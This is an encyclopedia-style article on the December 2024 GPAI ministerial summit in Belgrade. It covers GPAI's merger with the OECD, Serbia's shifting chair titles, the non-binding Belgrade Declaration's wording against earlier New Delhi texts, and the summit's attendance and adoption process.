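# The GPAI Belgrade Ministerial Summit of December 2024

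## How GPAI merged with the OECD and Serbia became its chair

The GPAI Belgrade Ministerial Summit was an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) policy that Serbia hosted on 3 and 4 December 2024. GPAI, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, dates from 2020. (European Union law also uses "GPAI" to mean "general-purpose AI", which is unrelated.) Five months before the summit, GPAI had merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. The merged body's ministers met for the first time in Belgrade and agreed on the non-binding Belgrade Declaration. The terms of the merger explain much of what happened at the summit and most of the confusion about Serbia's role.

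### Origins

France and Canada announced the plan for GPAI in 2019, according to the OECD's merger announcement (2024). Andrew Wyckoff's *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings, 2024) traces GPAI's history from Canada's earlier proposal for an International Panel on AI, analogous to the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. Every G7 government except the United States supported the idea at the Biarritz summit. The United States joined as a founding member in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The administration also favoured housing the body at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as its foundation.

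Those Principles are the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which its members adopted in May 2019 and updated in 2024. The OECD describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, but they are not legally binding. In the 2019 wording, people who build or run AI systems should respect human rights and the rule of law, disclose enough for people affected by a decision to challenge it, keep the systems secure and take responsibility for how they work. Governments should invest in research, prepare workers for change and cooperate with one another.

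Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020. Their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tied the new body to the OECD Recommendation and committed them to narrowing the gap between theory and practice on AI. The OECD would host a secretariat in Paris, and centres in Montreal and Paris would support the experts' practical projects. A third centre, in Tokyo, came later.

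GPAI was thus hosted by the OECD but was not part of it. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) required every publication to carry a disclaimer saying so. Members funded the secretariat through equal voluntary contributions.

Wyckoff thinks this design caused most of GPAI's later trouble. The substantive work went through the Montreal and Paris centres, so other members felt that the two founders controlled it. Governments found it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre, and uncertain funding led to frequent staff turnover. The experts believed they were there to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that GPAI should only supply practical tools for implementing it. The essay openly favours the merger, and its account of the experts' frustration is one observer's interpretation. But the Terms of Reference support what Wyckoff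 says about funding and mission. Under them, the secretariat depended on voluntary payments, and GPAI was confined to applying AI principles rather than developing high-level norms.

### The merger, step by step

A GPAI concept note of 26 June 2024 describes how the merger came about (GPAI, 2024). GPAI's Secretariat, which was based at the OECD, drafted it at the members' request. It is therefore an insider's account, but it is precise about dates.

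The OECD hosted the Secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members negotiated for part of 2023 but failed to agree on a replacement, for reasons not given in the note. They then backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to find a lasting model. At their New Delhi summit in December 2023, ministers welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. Few outsiders would have guessed that a merger would follow, because the same ministers promised in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) to strengthen its "independent and unique identity".

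The working group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council, the old GPAI's working-level meeting of all members:

- keep the existing governance structure, with a secretariat somewhere other than the OECD;
- create a new joint body with the OECD, under the GPAI name.

The options did not include continuing with the same structure and host. The Executive Council chose the joint body that day. It asked the working group to preserve GPAI's identity, include a broad range of countries, ensure that operations served the members, and make it easy to work with experts.

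The details took until the last week of June to settle, days before the hosting arrangement ran out on 30 June. On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft on condition that it explain more clearly the role of the Expert Support Centres, the institutes in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. One member then asked for further clarification, notably on the equal standing of members and on oversight of the budget. The Executive Council cleared the final version on 26 June and sent it to ministers, whose silence by 28 June would count as approval. The old rules normally allowed two weeks for objections, though the chair could shorten that.

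The immediate pressure to merge was that GPAI's secretariat was about to lose its home. Wyckoff presents the merger as a way to fix a muddled structure and mission, and perhaps it was that too. On 3 and 4 July ministers met again in New Delhi, where GPAI (2024) announced the "integrated partnership" of all OECD and GPAI members and annexed the concept note to its declaration.

### Who decides, and how

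The main working body of the merged GPAI is the Plenary, where officials from every member meet at least twice a year to approve the work programme and budget, decide on new members and clear reports for publication. The Council brings together the same members at ministerial level. It normally meets once a year to give general direction and endorse the Plenary's work and, according to the concept note, was expected to adopt a declaration each time. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but cannot make decisions. An expert community combines GPAI's Multistakeholder Expert Group with the OECD's own network, ONE AI. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* now puts this community at more than 500 specialists.

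Experts lost formal power in the merger, although official language describes the result as a multi-stakeholder partnership. In the old GPAI, they held six of the twelve seats on the Steering Committee, which drew up the annual work plan for governments to approve and could settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote. In the merged body, the co-chairs of the expert groups sit in the Plenary as observers, as do business, trade unions, civil society and the Expert Support Centres. Observers can speak but have no part in decisions. Experts may run projects outside the approved programme, but only under a separate "affiliated" brand and after members have had three weeks to comment.

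The merger also changed how member governments make decisions. The old GPAI took most decisions by a two-thirds majority when a member objected. The merged body works by consensus, so a single government can delay a work plan or keep an applicant out. The need for consensus slowed the first Plenary, held in Paris in November 2024. The draft work plan for 2025 contained around 20 projects, according to the *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024) by NICT, the Japanese institute that runs the Tokyo centre. Some OECD countries raised concerns about the timetable and the process for adopting the plan, and the Plenary left it for further consultation.

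"Equal footing" was the promise that mattered most to members outside the OECD. GPAI defined it in the concept note as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of how the partnership operates. That covers the work programme, governance and the admission of new members. To extend this to staffing, the OECD was arranging for nationals of every member to be eligible for Secretariat jobs.

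This equality is limited, because the partnership runs under the OECD's rules of procedure and the budget its members approve must be passed as part of the OECD's overall budget. Serbia has the same say as France inside GPAI, but it is not a member of the OECD, which provides most of the funding.

### What it costs

Under the old system, each member contributed EUR 54,000 to the Secretariat. After the merger, OECD countries support it through the OECD's core budget, to which they already contribute, and the others pay an annual fee initially set at EUR 20,000. For a country like Serbia, that is a cut of almost two thirds. Six such countries together bring in EUR 120,000 a year. Wyckoff estimates that any new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, so the fees can only be a small supplement to OECD funding. The change also solved the original problem, because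 under OECD financing rules members no longer needed a memorandum of understanding to fund the Secretariat.

The regular budget does not cover Council meetings. The chairing country is expected to pay for them, whether they take place at home or at OECD headquarters, although the note allows for other arrangements. Chairing GPAI therefore costs much more than being a member, and under the usual rule, Serbia was responsible for the cost of the Belgrade Council. The Expert Support Centres still rely on their own governments for funding.

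### Forty-four countries, plus the EU

According to official texts, the merged body had 44 countries at its launch, made up of the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The OECD also lists the European Union among GPAI's members but does not count it as a member country. The EU takes part under a protocol to the OECD's founding convention.

The old GPAI counted the EU as one of its 15 founders, so anyone comparing the two totals has to subtract it from the earlier figure or add it to the later one. The OECD's wording is confusing because it names the EU in the same sentence as the countries and then gives the total as "44 member countries". Two more countries have joined since.

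### Serbia's titles

Serbia joined GPAI in 2022, two years after the partnership was founded, according to the Science Fund of the Republic of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Summit 2024 held in Belgrade* (2024). On 7 March 2024, Serbian president Aleksandar Vučić announced that Serbia would chair GPAI for three years. The news agency Tanjug (2024) reported that it would be co-chair in the first and third years and lead chair in the second. In the Government of Serbia's *Serbia to chair GPAI for next three years*, science minister Jelena Begović described the roles more exactly as incoming chair, lead chair and outgoing chair.

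Under GPAI's old rules, three countries led its Council in staggered one-year terms, and each year the members elected a new incoming chair by simple majority. In 2024 Japan was outgoing chair, India was Lead Chair and Serbia was incoming chair. Vučić announced a three-year succession on 7 March, the same day the Executive Council chose the merger. The merged body has no such sequence. Its Plenary picks a chair or two co-chairs each year by consensus, and they also lead the Steering Group and the Council.

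The concept note set rules for the transition between the two systems. These left one co-chair position for 2025 open for the Plenary to fill, and Slovakia took it.

| Period | Body | In the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | Council of the old GPAI, New Delhi | India, as Lead Chair |
| Rest of 2024 | Plenary and Steering Group of the merged GPAI | India and Slovakia |
| December 2024 | Council of the merged GPAI, Belgrade | Serbia |
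| 2025 | Plenary, Steering Group and Council | Serbia and Slovakia |

Slovakia had its place beside India in 2024 because it chaired the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, where member governments' AI officials meet. Serbia hosted the Belgrade summit as incoming chair, just as India had hosted the December 2023 summit while Japan was still Lead Chair.

The old titles stayed in use. In July 2024 ministers in New Delhi welcomed Serbia's election as "Lead Chair of GPAI for 2024-25" while announcing the new partnership, which would have no lead chair. The Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024) still describes Serbia as lead chair for 2025. On the summit's opening day, NITRA's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit opened in Belgrade* (2024) announced that Serbia had taken over the "presidency" from India, a title that appears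 in neither set of rules. The Belgrade Declaration (GPAI, 2024) is itself inconsistent, first placing the December summit under Serbia and Slovakia as "Co-Chairs", then calling Serbia the "2025 GPAI co-Chair" a few lines later.

The OECD's opening speech, in its *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), described Serbia most accurately, as the "incoming co-Chair". The speaker thanked India and Slovakia for steering the partnership's development so far, which suggests that little of the merger was Serbia's doing. Serbia was close to the discussions because it sat on the old Steering Committee with India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. But the concept note attributes no proposal to Serbia and does not name the 18 countries in the working group. The structure, fees and voting rules were settled by the time Begović took the chair in Belgrade. Serbia had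 been elected to a year as sole lead chair, but the merger reduced this to a year as co-chair, with no guaranteed role afterwards.

### In what sense Belgrade was "first"

India's government counted the July 2024 session as the sixth meeting of GPAI's Ministerial Council (Press Information Bureau, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024*, 2024), which would make Belgrade the seventh. The merged body had also met before Belgrade, at a Plenary in Paris in November.

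The Belgrade summit was the first meeting of the merged body's Council. The OECD's *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* describes it that way, while the official record of the session, GPAI (2025), calls it the first Council since the announcement in New Delhi. The July meeting is harder to classify. The concept note lists it as an "exceptional" session among the transitional arrangements for the new Council, but India chaired it as Lead Chair, with Japan and Serbia in their old supporting roles, and the ministers issued their declaration as ministers of the existing GPAI. OECD countries that had never joined the old partnership had their first Council as full members in Belgrade.

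## What the Belgrade Declaration says and what it took from New Delhi

The declaration that ministers agreed in Belgrade is two pages long. It follows the usual diplomatic form, with a preamble where ministers explain their reasons and give credit, followed by seven operative paragraphs where they state what they intend to do. It is the fourth in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, after one from Tokyo in 2022 and two from New Delhi, in December 2023 and July 2024. Much of its wording comes from New Delhi.

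The Belgrade Declaration is not legally binding. EU governments approved the text on 19 December 2024 under the heading "non-binding instruments", according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). The Council also recorded that they had used the same heading in July for the New Delhi declaration and the concept note on the merger. The wording fits that label. Ministers "affirm", "support" and "look forward", but they set no targets or budget and assigned nobody to check whether members keep their commitments. The only dates in the text are those of meetings and the years of the chairs' terms.

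### The preamble

In the preamble published by GPAI, ministers begin with the shared values of individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights. They then recall the July merger and confirm that the merged body's official name is GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

They do not explain the uncertainty, but it probably came from the wording of earlier documents. In the concept note on the merger, GPAI's Secretariat called the new body "the integrated partnership" throughout and treated GPAI as a brand. Ministers used the same phrase in seven of the 19 points of their July declaration. They also invited countries to join "regardless of their current membership status in the GPAI or OECD", as if GPAI were still the older, smaller group. This could leave readers unsure whether GPAI was an organisation, a label, or a body that had just ended. The Belgrade clause settled the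 name, but the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* still has "an integrated partnership on AI under the GPAI brand".

Ministers then commend "noteworthy progress and achievements" under India and Slovakia, while they support Serbia in a "continued effort to drive consensus on its new model". The wording differs partly because Serbia's year as co-chair had not begun. But the phrase about consensus also suggests that members were still working out how the merged body should run, five months after announcing it, as does the work plan they had left unfinished at the November Plenary. The praise is boilerplate, since ministers had used almost the same words in December 2023 to acknowledge the leadership of Japan, with India and France in support.

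In the softer clauses that follow, ministers recognise that AI could help sustainable development and that digital divides exist between and within countries. They also take note of other international AI initiatives, without naming any.

The preamble ends with the document's broadest commitment, in which ministers agree to build on the OECD AI Principles and GPAI's own work to promote AI that is safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric, ethical, rights-respecting and inclusive. *Australia supports collaborative AI research through GPAI Belgrade Declaration*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats this as central to the text because it commits members to safe and trustworthy AI across the system's lifecycle. But it adds very little to their existing commitments. According to the Secretariat's concept note, every member had already adhered either to the OECD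 Recommendation or to principles copied word for word from it into the old GPAI's Terms of Reference. Only a government already falling short of that earlier undertaking would have to change its practice to meet this one.

### What a member would have to do

Only three of the seven operative paragraphs contain promises of action: to produce analysis and best practices, publish GPAI's work, and meet again in Bratislava. The other four mostly express attitudes.

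Most of the substance is in the first paragraph. Ministers affirm GPAI's commitment to "evidence-based analysis and development of best practices" on topics such as:

- employment and labour;
- data governance, including data protection and privacy;
- intellectual property;
- the identification and mitigation of risks;
- AI's environmental impacts;
- sustainable agriculture;
- biotechnology;
- ways to narrow global AI divides, from infrastructure, data and resources to gender equality and the barriers that people with disabilities face.

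The words "such as" make the list illustrative, so GPAI could skip a topic without breaking the promise. The promise also applies to GPAI as a body, and an individual member keeps it by taking part in a fairly slow drafting process set out in the Secretariat's concept note. The Secretariat prepares an outline with the relevant experts and shows it to the Steering Group, then to the Plenary. It then writes the full report in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary either comments again or approves the report for release. A member therefore has to nominate experts, read drafts and refrain from blocking work that everyone else wants, but it does not have to change anything at home. Because ministers included "ongoing" analysis, GPAI was already keeping the promise when they made it.

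In the second paragraph, ministers call on governments, companies of any size, universities, technical communities, unions, civil society and international organisations to "engage with us" in treating AI as a catalyst for development while reducing its risks. Because the list includes governments, the ministers are partly addressing themselves. It is hard to think of anything a member could do that would clearly violate this call.

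The third paragraph makes a slightly stronger commitment. In it, ministers support the public dissemination of GPAI's work so that all nations can benefit from it. Since the Plenary must declassify a report before GPAI can publish it, a government that routinely held up publication would be contradicting the declaration. Ministers do not specify which documents should be published, or when. They also thank India again, this time for bringing members and experts together in virtual meetings.

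In the fourth paragraph, ministers look forward to welcoming new members, "including developing and emerging economies", and to working more closely with countries and organisations outside GPAI. The paragraph does not oblige members to admit anyone, and the Declaration does not set out the conditions of entry. The OECD now asks applicants to adhere to its Recommendation, show an active record on responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts in the field. They must keep meeting these conditions after they join. The published conditions are the same for poorer countries, which also pay the standard annual fee.

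In the fifth paragraph, ministers acknowledge the preparations for the AI Action Summit that France was to hold in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and look forward to "meeting and contributing". The text does not specify what members should contribute, so a member could satisfy it by sending a delegation.

The sixth commits members to "constructive dialogue" through GPAI, which in practice means attending and taking part in discussions. Ministers add that the sciences have a critical role in responding to complex challenges.

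In the seventh paragraph, they look forward to continuing in 2025 under Serbia and Slovakia, and commit to meeting again "as this grouping" in Bratislava. This is the easiest promise to check, because Slovakia had to host a meeting and the others had to attend. The paragraph gives no month, but according to GPAI's record, Begović told the session it would take place at the end of 2025.

Begović later described the Declaration as much stronger than it is. In Tanjug's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on AI officially adopted* (2024), she said it was significant because it "insists on mechanisms whereby AI will be regulated legally and ethically". The text contains no such mechanisms. It does not use the word "regulation", and comes closest to the subject in the preamble, which says that international cooperation helps "effective governance". Tanjug's *Begovic* (2024) was also wrong to report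 that the Declaration aims to promote AI "as a protector of intellectual property". The Declaration lists intellectual property among the subjects for GPAI to study, but does not suggest what the study should conclude.

### What changed since New Delhi

The three texts have different purposes. GPAI's declaration of December 2023 has 14 paragraphs, mostly on what the old partnership should work on and why. In July 2024 GPAI ministers used most of their 19 points to announce the merger and describe how it would operate. In Belgrade they returned to what the partnership should work on, but usually covered a subject in a phrase where the 2023 text has a paragraph.

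| Theme | New Delhi, December 2023 | New Delhi, July 2024 | Belgrade, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | No mention | The main announcement | A reminder in the preamble, plus the name |
| Equal footing | No mention | Three separate points | One mention, in the preamble |
| New members | Diverse membership, with a focus on low and middle-income countries | The same focus, an open call to join, and admission by consensus | A welcome that includes developing and emerging economies |
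| Developing countries | Access to computing, data and software; help with skills and infrastructure | Narrower digital divides | Narrower divides, as a subject for analysis |
| Agriculture | A full paragraph, as a "new thematic priority" | No mention | Two words in a list |
| Safety | Several named harms; advanced and generative AI | A longer list of harms; advanced AI and malicious uses | One topic in a list of eight |
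| Other forums | G7, G20, Bletchley, UNESCO and other UN bodies | G7, G20, Council of Europe, Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and UNESCO's Recommendation | Paris |

Some earlier passages are almost unchanged. The sixth operative paragraph is a lightly edited version of a point near the end of the July text. In both, ministers promise "constructive dialogue" towards a shared vision that leaves no one behind. In Belgrade they changed "the integrated partnership" to "the GPAI", in line with the new clause on the name. They also added the sciences and replaced prosperity with safety in the phrase "peace, prosperity, and sustainable development". The thanks to India for closer "Member-Expert collaboration" and greater visibility come from the 2023 declaration.

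The most important omission is what governments promised to do at home. In 2023 ministers promised to keep working "within our respective jurisdictions" for safe and trustworthy AI, through regulations, policies and standards where appropriate. They also promised to adopt relevant GPAI projects in ways that suited their own countries. Neither promise appears in the July or Belgrade texts. Begović's talk of regulation fits the 2023 text better than the one she was presenting, although even the 2023 text had no enforcement mechanism. No source explains the omission. Drafters may have thought the OECD Recommendation, which includes advice for national policy, made the domestic promises redundant.

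The Belgrade Declaration also drops the word "independent" from its description of GPAI. In July, ministers had recalled their 2023 pledge to strengthen GPAI's independence while announcing the merger that made the pledge difficult to keep. The December text describes GPAI as "unique, diverse and inclusive" and working "in collaboration and convergence" with the OECD.

The Belgrade Declaration is probably not a retreat from equal footing for countries outside the OECD, even though it mentions the idea only once and ministers had raised it in three points in July. The rule itself is in the concept note, which the declaration does not change, and the preamble repeats the phrase when it recalls the merger.

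The treatment of developing countries changed more. In 2023 ministers backed India's plan for projects to widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. In Belgrade they asked only for analysis of how to close gaps in access, which costs less than such projects but also does less to widen access. They also weakened their language on membership, replacing a "particular focus" on low and middle-income countries with a welcome that includes developing ones. The Belgrade list is more specific, however, about who might be left out. It includes gender and disability, which appear in neither New Delhi text. The closest match is a 2023 reference to under-represented and vulnerable groups.

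The Belgrade Declaration drops almost all references to other forums. In July, ministers had reaffirmed both UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the OECD's recommendation on AI. The Belgrade text mentions only the OECD's, because members could not agree on mentioning UNESCO. It also drops the references to the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

### AI risk

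Ministers used the word "risk" three times in the Belgrade text. They consider it important to reduce risks across the lifecycle of an AI system, list risk identification and mitigation among GPAI's topics, and ask stakeholders to embrace AI while mitigating "its associated risks". They do not say what could go wrong, how badly, or with which kinds of system. They also do not separately mention advanced models or generative AI, although ministers had named generative AI in 2023.

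The New Delhi declaration of July 2024 was far more explicit about the dangers of AI, "particularly advanced AI systems". Its point on the subject covers safety and security, malicious uses, disinformation, discriminatory bias, lack of transparency, and threats to human rights and the wellbeing of children. It also covers damage to intellectual property, personal data, the environment and the future of work. This second group of concerns reappears in the Belgrade declaration, but as neutral subjects for research: "privacy", "environmental impacts", "employment and labour". The Belgrade declaration does not mention malicious use, disinformation or children's wellbeing.

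A charitable reading is that ministers saw no need to repeat the list, since they recalled the July declaration in their preamble and withdrew nothing in it. The Belgrade declaration's single line on the subject could also cover a lot of work. According to the concept note, the OECD's expert network already had groups on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents and AI futures, all of which were to join the merged body's new expert community.

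Still, ministers use a declaration to tell officials what matters most, and in this one they did not rank their priorities. Risk has the same standing in the list as agriculture. A government could cite the Belgrade text as permission for GPAI to study the most capable models, or just as easily to spend the money on farming instead. The wider summit did not give risk much more time. In the programme published by OECD (2024), the session on AI risks lasted an hour and came just before the closing, after the ministerial Council had ended.

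### Whether the hosts left their mark

Two of the eight topics, agriculture and biotechnology, seem to have come from the countries that hosted the summits. No source names the government that proposed either topic, so this is an inference, and it is stronger for Serbia than for India.

Agriculture first appeared in a GPAI declaration in New Delhi in December 2023. The paragraph on it is among the longest in that text and ranges from food production to soil quality and farm workers. Deccan Herald's *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that India's minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar highlighted agriculture and healthcare when he presented the declaration to the press. The topic came up again at a Council meeting that India hosted in February 2026, and the co-chairs' statement from GPAI (2026) lists AI's effect on agriculture among the members' key projects.

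India also held the chair in July 2024, but that month's declaration doesn't mention agriculture. Singapore and South Korea, not India, issued the 2026 statement as co-chairs. Other members also wanted the topic. The Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia at Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit in India* records that Slovenia welcomed sustainable agriculture as a theme in 2023, along with climate change and global health. Serbia had its own reasons to like the topic, and the Belgrade programme included a session on farming and climate. The safest conclusion is that India's summit put agriculture on GPAI's agenda and several governments were happy to keep it there.

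Biotechnology is easier to trace. It appears in neither New Delhi text, and none of the expert groups listed in the concept note was devoted to it, but Serbia had been promoting it for years. In October 2022 then prime minister Ana Brnabić placed it "among the most important priorities of the new Government", according to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Serbia Launched at Biotech Future Forum* (2022). The main project is the BIO4 Campus, a research centre in Belgrade for biotechnology, biomedicine, bioinformatics and biodiversity. The Government of Serbia's *Serbia's positioning as leader in science, innovation* reports Begović as saying that the campus should make Serbia a key European and global centre for the field.

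She also linked the two projects in public. At a reception held by Serbia's mission to the UN before the summit, she spoke about the campus and the coming GPAI presidency in the same address, according to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia rapidly developing, keeping pace with new technologies*. Her scientific background may also help explain the new line about the sciences. The Delphi Economic Forum credits her with more than 27 years in molecular genetics, genetic engineering and biotechnology.

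The summit programme included a 15-minute main-hall presentation about the campus, straight after one about Expo 2027, the exhibition Belgrade is to host. The summit also included a panel on biotechnology in medical diagnosis, organised by the acting director of the Science Fund of the Republic of Serbia. When the Serbian government announced that the Declaration had been adopted, its summary of the priorities, as relayed by the World Internet Conference (2024), included biotechnology but not agriculture.

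The evidence is circumstantial, however. A science minister who cares about biotechnology would have given it a place at her summit no matter who suggested the word for the Declaration, and all the other members accepted the word. Ministers also did not say what they meant by it. The Declaration has only the one word, which would cover both using AI to help doctors find a disease earlier and using it to help make a dangerous pathogen. The Belgrade panel was about the medical uses.

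## Who attended, how the text was adopted and how it was received

The summit took place over two days at the Palace of Serbia in Belgrade. *Belgrade to host the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit in December* (2024), published by the Serbian Ministry of Science, Technological Development and Innovation, lists five organisers: the National Assembly, the Government, the ministry itself, the Office for IT and eGovernment, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Serbia's president and the OECD supported the summit. Most published accounts of it come from these bodies or from outlets repeating them. The best check on those accounts is GPAI's own record of the ministers' closed meeting, which it marked "For Official Use".

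### The two days

The first day was largely ceremonial, with speeches, a group photograph, a panel of ministers and a gala dinner. Prime Minister Miloš Vučević presented Serbia as an early mover on AI. According to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia seeks best possible starting position in new industrial revolution*, he told delegates that in 2019 Serbia had become the first country in Southeast Europe, and the 26th in the world, to adopt a national AI strategy. He expected a new strategy, running to 2030, by the end of the year.

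The OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, almost certainly gave its opening speech. The OECD's *Official Opening of the Ministerial Summit* (2024) listed him for the opening slot with Vučević and Ana Brnabić, by then president of the National Assembly, and NITRA reported that all three spoke. Cormann was also in Belgrade that day to meet Vučević, according to Tanjug's *Vucevic, Cormann discuss investments, development of new technologies* (2024). There is some room for doubt because his deputy, Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, represented the OECD in the Council the next day.

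In the text published by the OECD, Cormann set out four priorities for the partnership:

- helping countries write and carry out national AI policies, with a toolkit for assessing how well they follow the OECD AI Principles;
- measuring countries' AI capacity, through an OECD AI Index and a database of public cloud computing resources;
- strengthening AI safety, with a common framework for reporting AI incidents and hazards;
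- addressing AI's environmental impact, with a technical standard for measuring it.

These are plans for actual products, so the speech is a better guide to the intended work than the Declaration's list of topics. The speech also gives safety more weight. Cormann said that generative AI incidents and hazards reported by reputable news outlets had increased 53-fold since late 2022. But that figure measures news coverage, and ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so a steep rise from a very low base was to be expected.

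*Responsibility for safe and sustainable management of AI*, an article in the Vietnamese Communist Party's newspaper Nhan Dan, reports that Cormann called for "a robust global legal framework". In the published speech, he asked only for "policy and regulatory best practice", ideally coordinated across the world. He may have departed from his script, but the newspaper seems to have paraphrased him loosely.

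The OECD's programme for the rest of the opening included two AI researchers well known for warning about advanced systems. It listed Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, in the same session as the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. The OECD's *Official Opening of the Ministerial Summit (continuation)* (2024) listed Yoshua Bengio of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. However, the programme shows only who was due to speak, and the hosts' reports concentrate on the politicians.

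Begović joined the ministers' panel that afternoon. According to Energy Portal's *The Role of Government and Education in Artificial Intelligence Development*, she argued for global agreement on AI rules, because regions with differing regulations risk losing companies. She thought GPAI and the OECD could lead this effort.

Most of the specialist discussion took place on the second day. The OECD's *All sessions* (2024) shows that the panels on regulation, agriculture, data governance and medical diagnosis all overlapped with the ministers' Council meeting, so any head of delegation who stayed for the whole Council missed them. The speakers on regulation were to include Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and a first vice-minister from Kazakhstan, which does not belong to GPAI. The panels could hardly have influenced the Declaration, since members had already negotiated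 its wording.

Begović chaired the Council's private meeting, which lasted two and a half hours. Before the ministers turned to the Declaration, Karine Perset of the Secretariat reported on the November Plenary, and the three Expert Support Centres described their work. Perset also gave what GPAI recorded as a "preliminary outline" of projects for 2025, and the Secretariat was still drafting the work plan.

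### Who came

GPAI attached a list of "confirmed" heads of delegation to the record, covering the EU and 36 of the 44 member countries. The heads from Ireland, Senegal, Singapore, South Korea and Türkiye took part online, and those from the other 31 countries attended in person. All six non-OECD members were represented, two of them online.

The eight missing countries are Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, New Zealand and Spain. Some of their officials or experts may have attended the public sessions, but GPAI lists nobody speaking for them in the Council.

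Although Belgrade was a ministerial meeting, only two of the 36 heads of delegation were certainly full ministers. The record gives few ranks, so the table below fills some of the gaps from the OECD's *Event Programme* (2024), which lists several of them as speakers.

| Rank or title | Heads of delegation |
|---|---|
| Minister | Portugal, Serbia |
| Minister of state or deputy minister | Greece, India |
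| State secretary | France, Slovakia |
| "H.E.", office not given | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Colombia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Israel, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Mexico, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye, United States |
| Mr, Ms or Dr, office not given | Belgium, Canada, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway, Poland, Senegal, Slovenia, United Kingdom |

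"H.E." (His or Her Excellency) is weak evidence of rank, because governments use it for both ministers and ambassadors, and GPAI also gave it to both state secretaries. Many of the 19 people with that title were probably ambassadors already posted in Belgrade, since that is the cheapest way for a country to be represented at a meeting abroad. The 11 with ordinary titles were more likely officials. These guesses don't give a reliable total for ministers, ambassadors or civil servants.

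The record also slightly overstates the rank of India's Jitin Prasada, listing him as Minister of Electronics and Information Technology. The programme and IndiaAI's *India's vision for AI* both list him as Minister of State, a more junior post.

Some governments had an ambassador at the summit but had someone else lead their delegation. UNDP's *The Role of International Cooperation in the Responsible Use of AI* (2024) describes a UNDP side event where the ambassadors of Canada and France and the United Kingdom's deputy ambassador spoke. None of them appears on the Council list.

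UNESCO and the OECD's advisory bodies for business, trade unions and the internet's technical community had representatives at the Council. The attendance list includes no equivalent body for civil society, although civil society has observer status in the Plenary.

Begović gave a higher figure for attendance. Tanjug reported on the afternoon of 4 December that she had said all 45 countries at the ministerial summit had agreed to adopt the Declaration. This cannot be the number of countries in the Council, but it matches the number of GPAI members including the EU, so she or the agency probably confused the number of members with the number present.

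In the Government of Serbia's *Serbia dedicated partner in advancement, application of artificial intelligence*, she more carefully claimed support from "all the member states present" and also said that more than 45 international delegations attended the wider gathering. That figure is plausible, since the Council list alone comes to 42 with the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the three advisory bodies, and at least one non-member government was due to send a speaker.

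Figures for the whole summit vary even more. In early November the ministry expected over 500 international experts. The OECD's *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia* (2024) listed 500 or more attendees but 100 or more experts. A later version of that page, the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit 2024* (2024), raised the number of attendees to 1,200 and left the number of experts at 100. On the opening day NITRA reported more than 130 delegates and 1,000 experts, and UNDP repeated those numbers afterwards.

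A year later, Badža (2025), in *Deepening global recognition*, gave a still higher total of more than 1,500 participants, including 148 delegates and over 500 experts. The programme lists him as an adviser to Brnabić and as moderator of the ministers' panel, so he was not a detached observer. He also misdates the summit to 2023.

The thousand "experts" were probably all the attendees, since Begović spoke of over 1,000 participants, including experts, business leaders and officials. That number is plausible for a free-standing event with 26 sessions, but it comes only from the organisers.

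### From agreement to adoption

Work on the text began before the Belgrade summit. By 18 November, the European Commission had prepared a note on its plan to negotiate and endorse the Declaration, listed in the Austrian Parliament's *Note on the Commission's intention to negotiate and endorse the Declaration* (2024). GPAI's members settled the wording in drafting sessions, so little remained to discuss when Begović presented the draft on 4 December. One member had asked to delete the word "we" from the start of each sentence, and Begović accepted this as a point of grammar.

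Delegations then supported the text. Several stressed that GPAI needed an inclusive and diverse membership, and others wanted it to do more to involve people outside government.

A proposal to mention UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI failed. Begović replied that the membership was "not fully aligned" on the reference and proposed keeping to the negotiated draft, though she said continued collaboration with UNESCO mattered to GPAI. The record does not show which delegation made the proposal or who opposed it, but one objection would have been enough to block it under the consensus rule. Since ministers had reaffirmed the Recommendation in July, either a government had changed its position or the resistance came from one of the OECD countries that had never belonged to the old GPAI.

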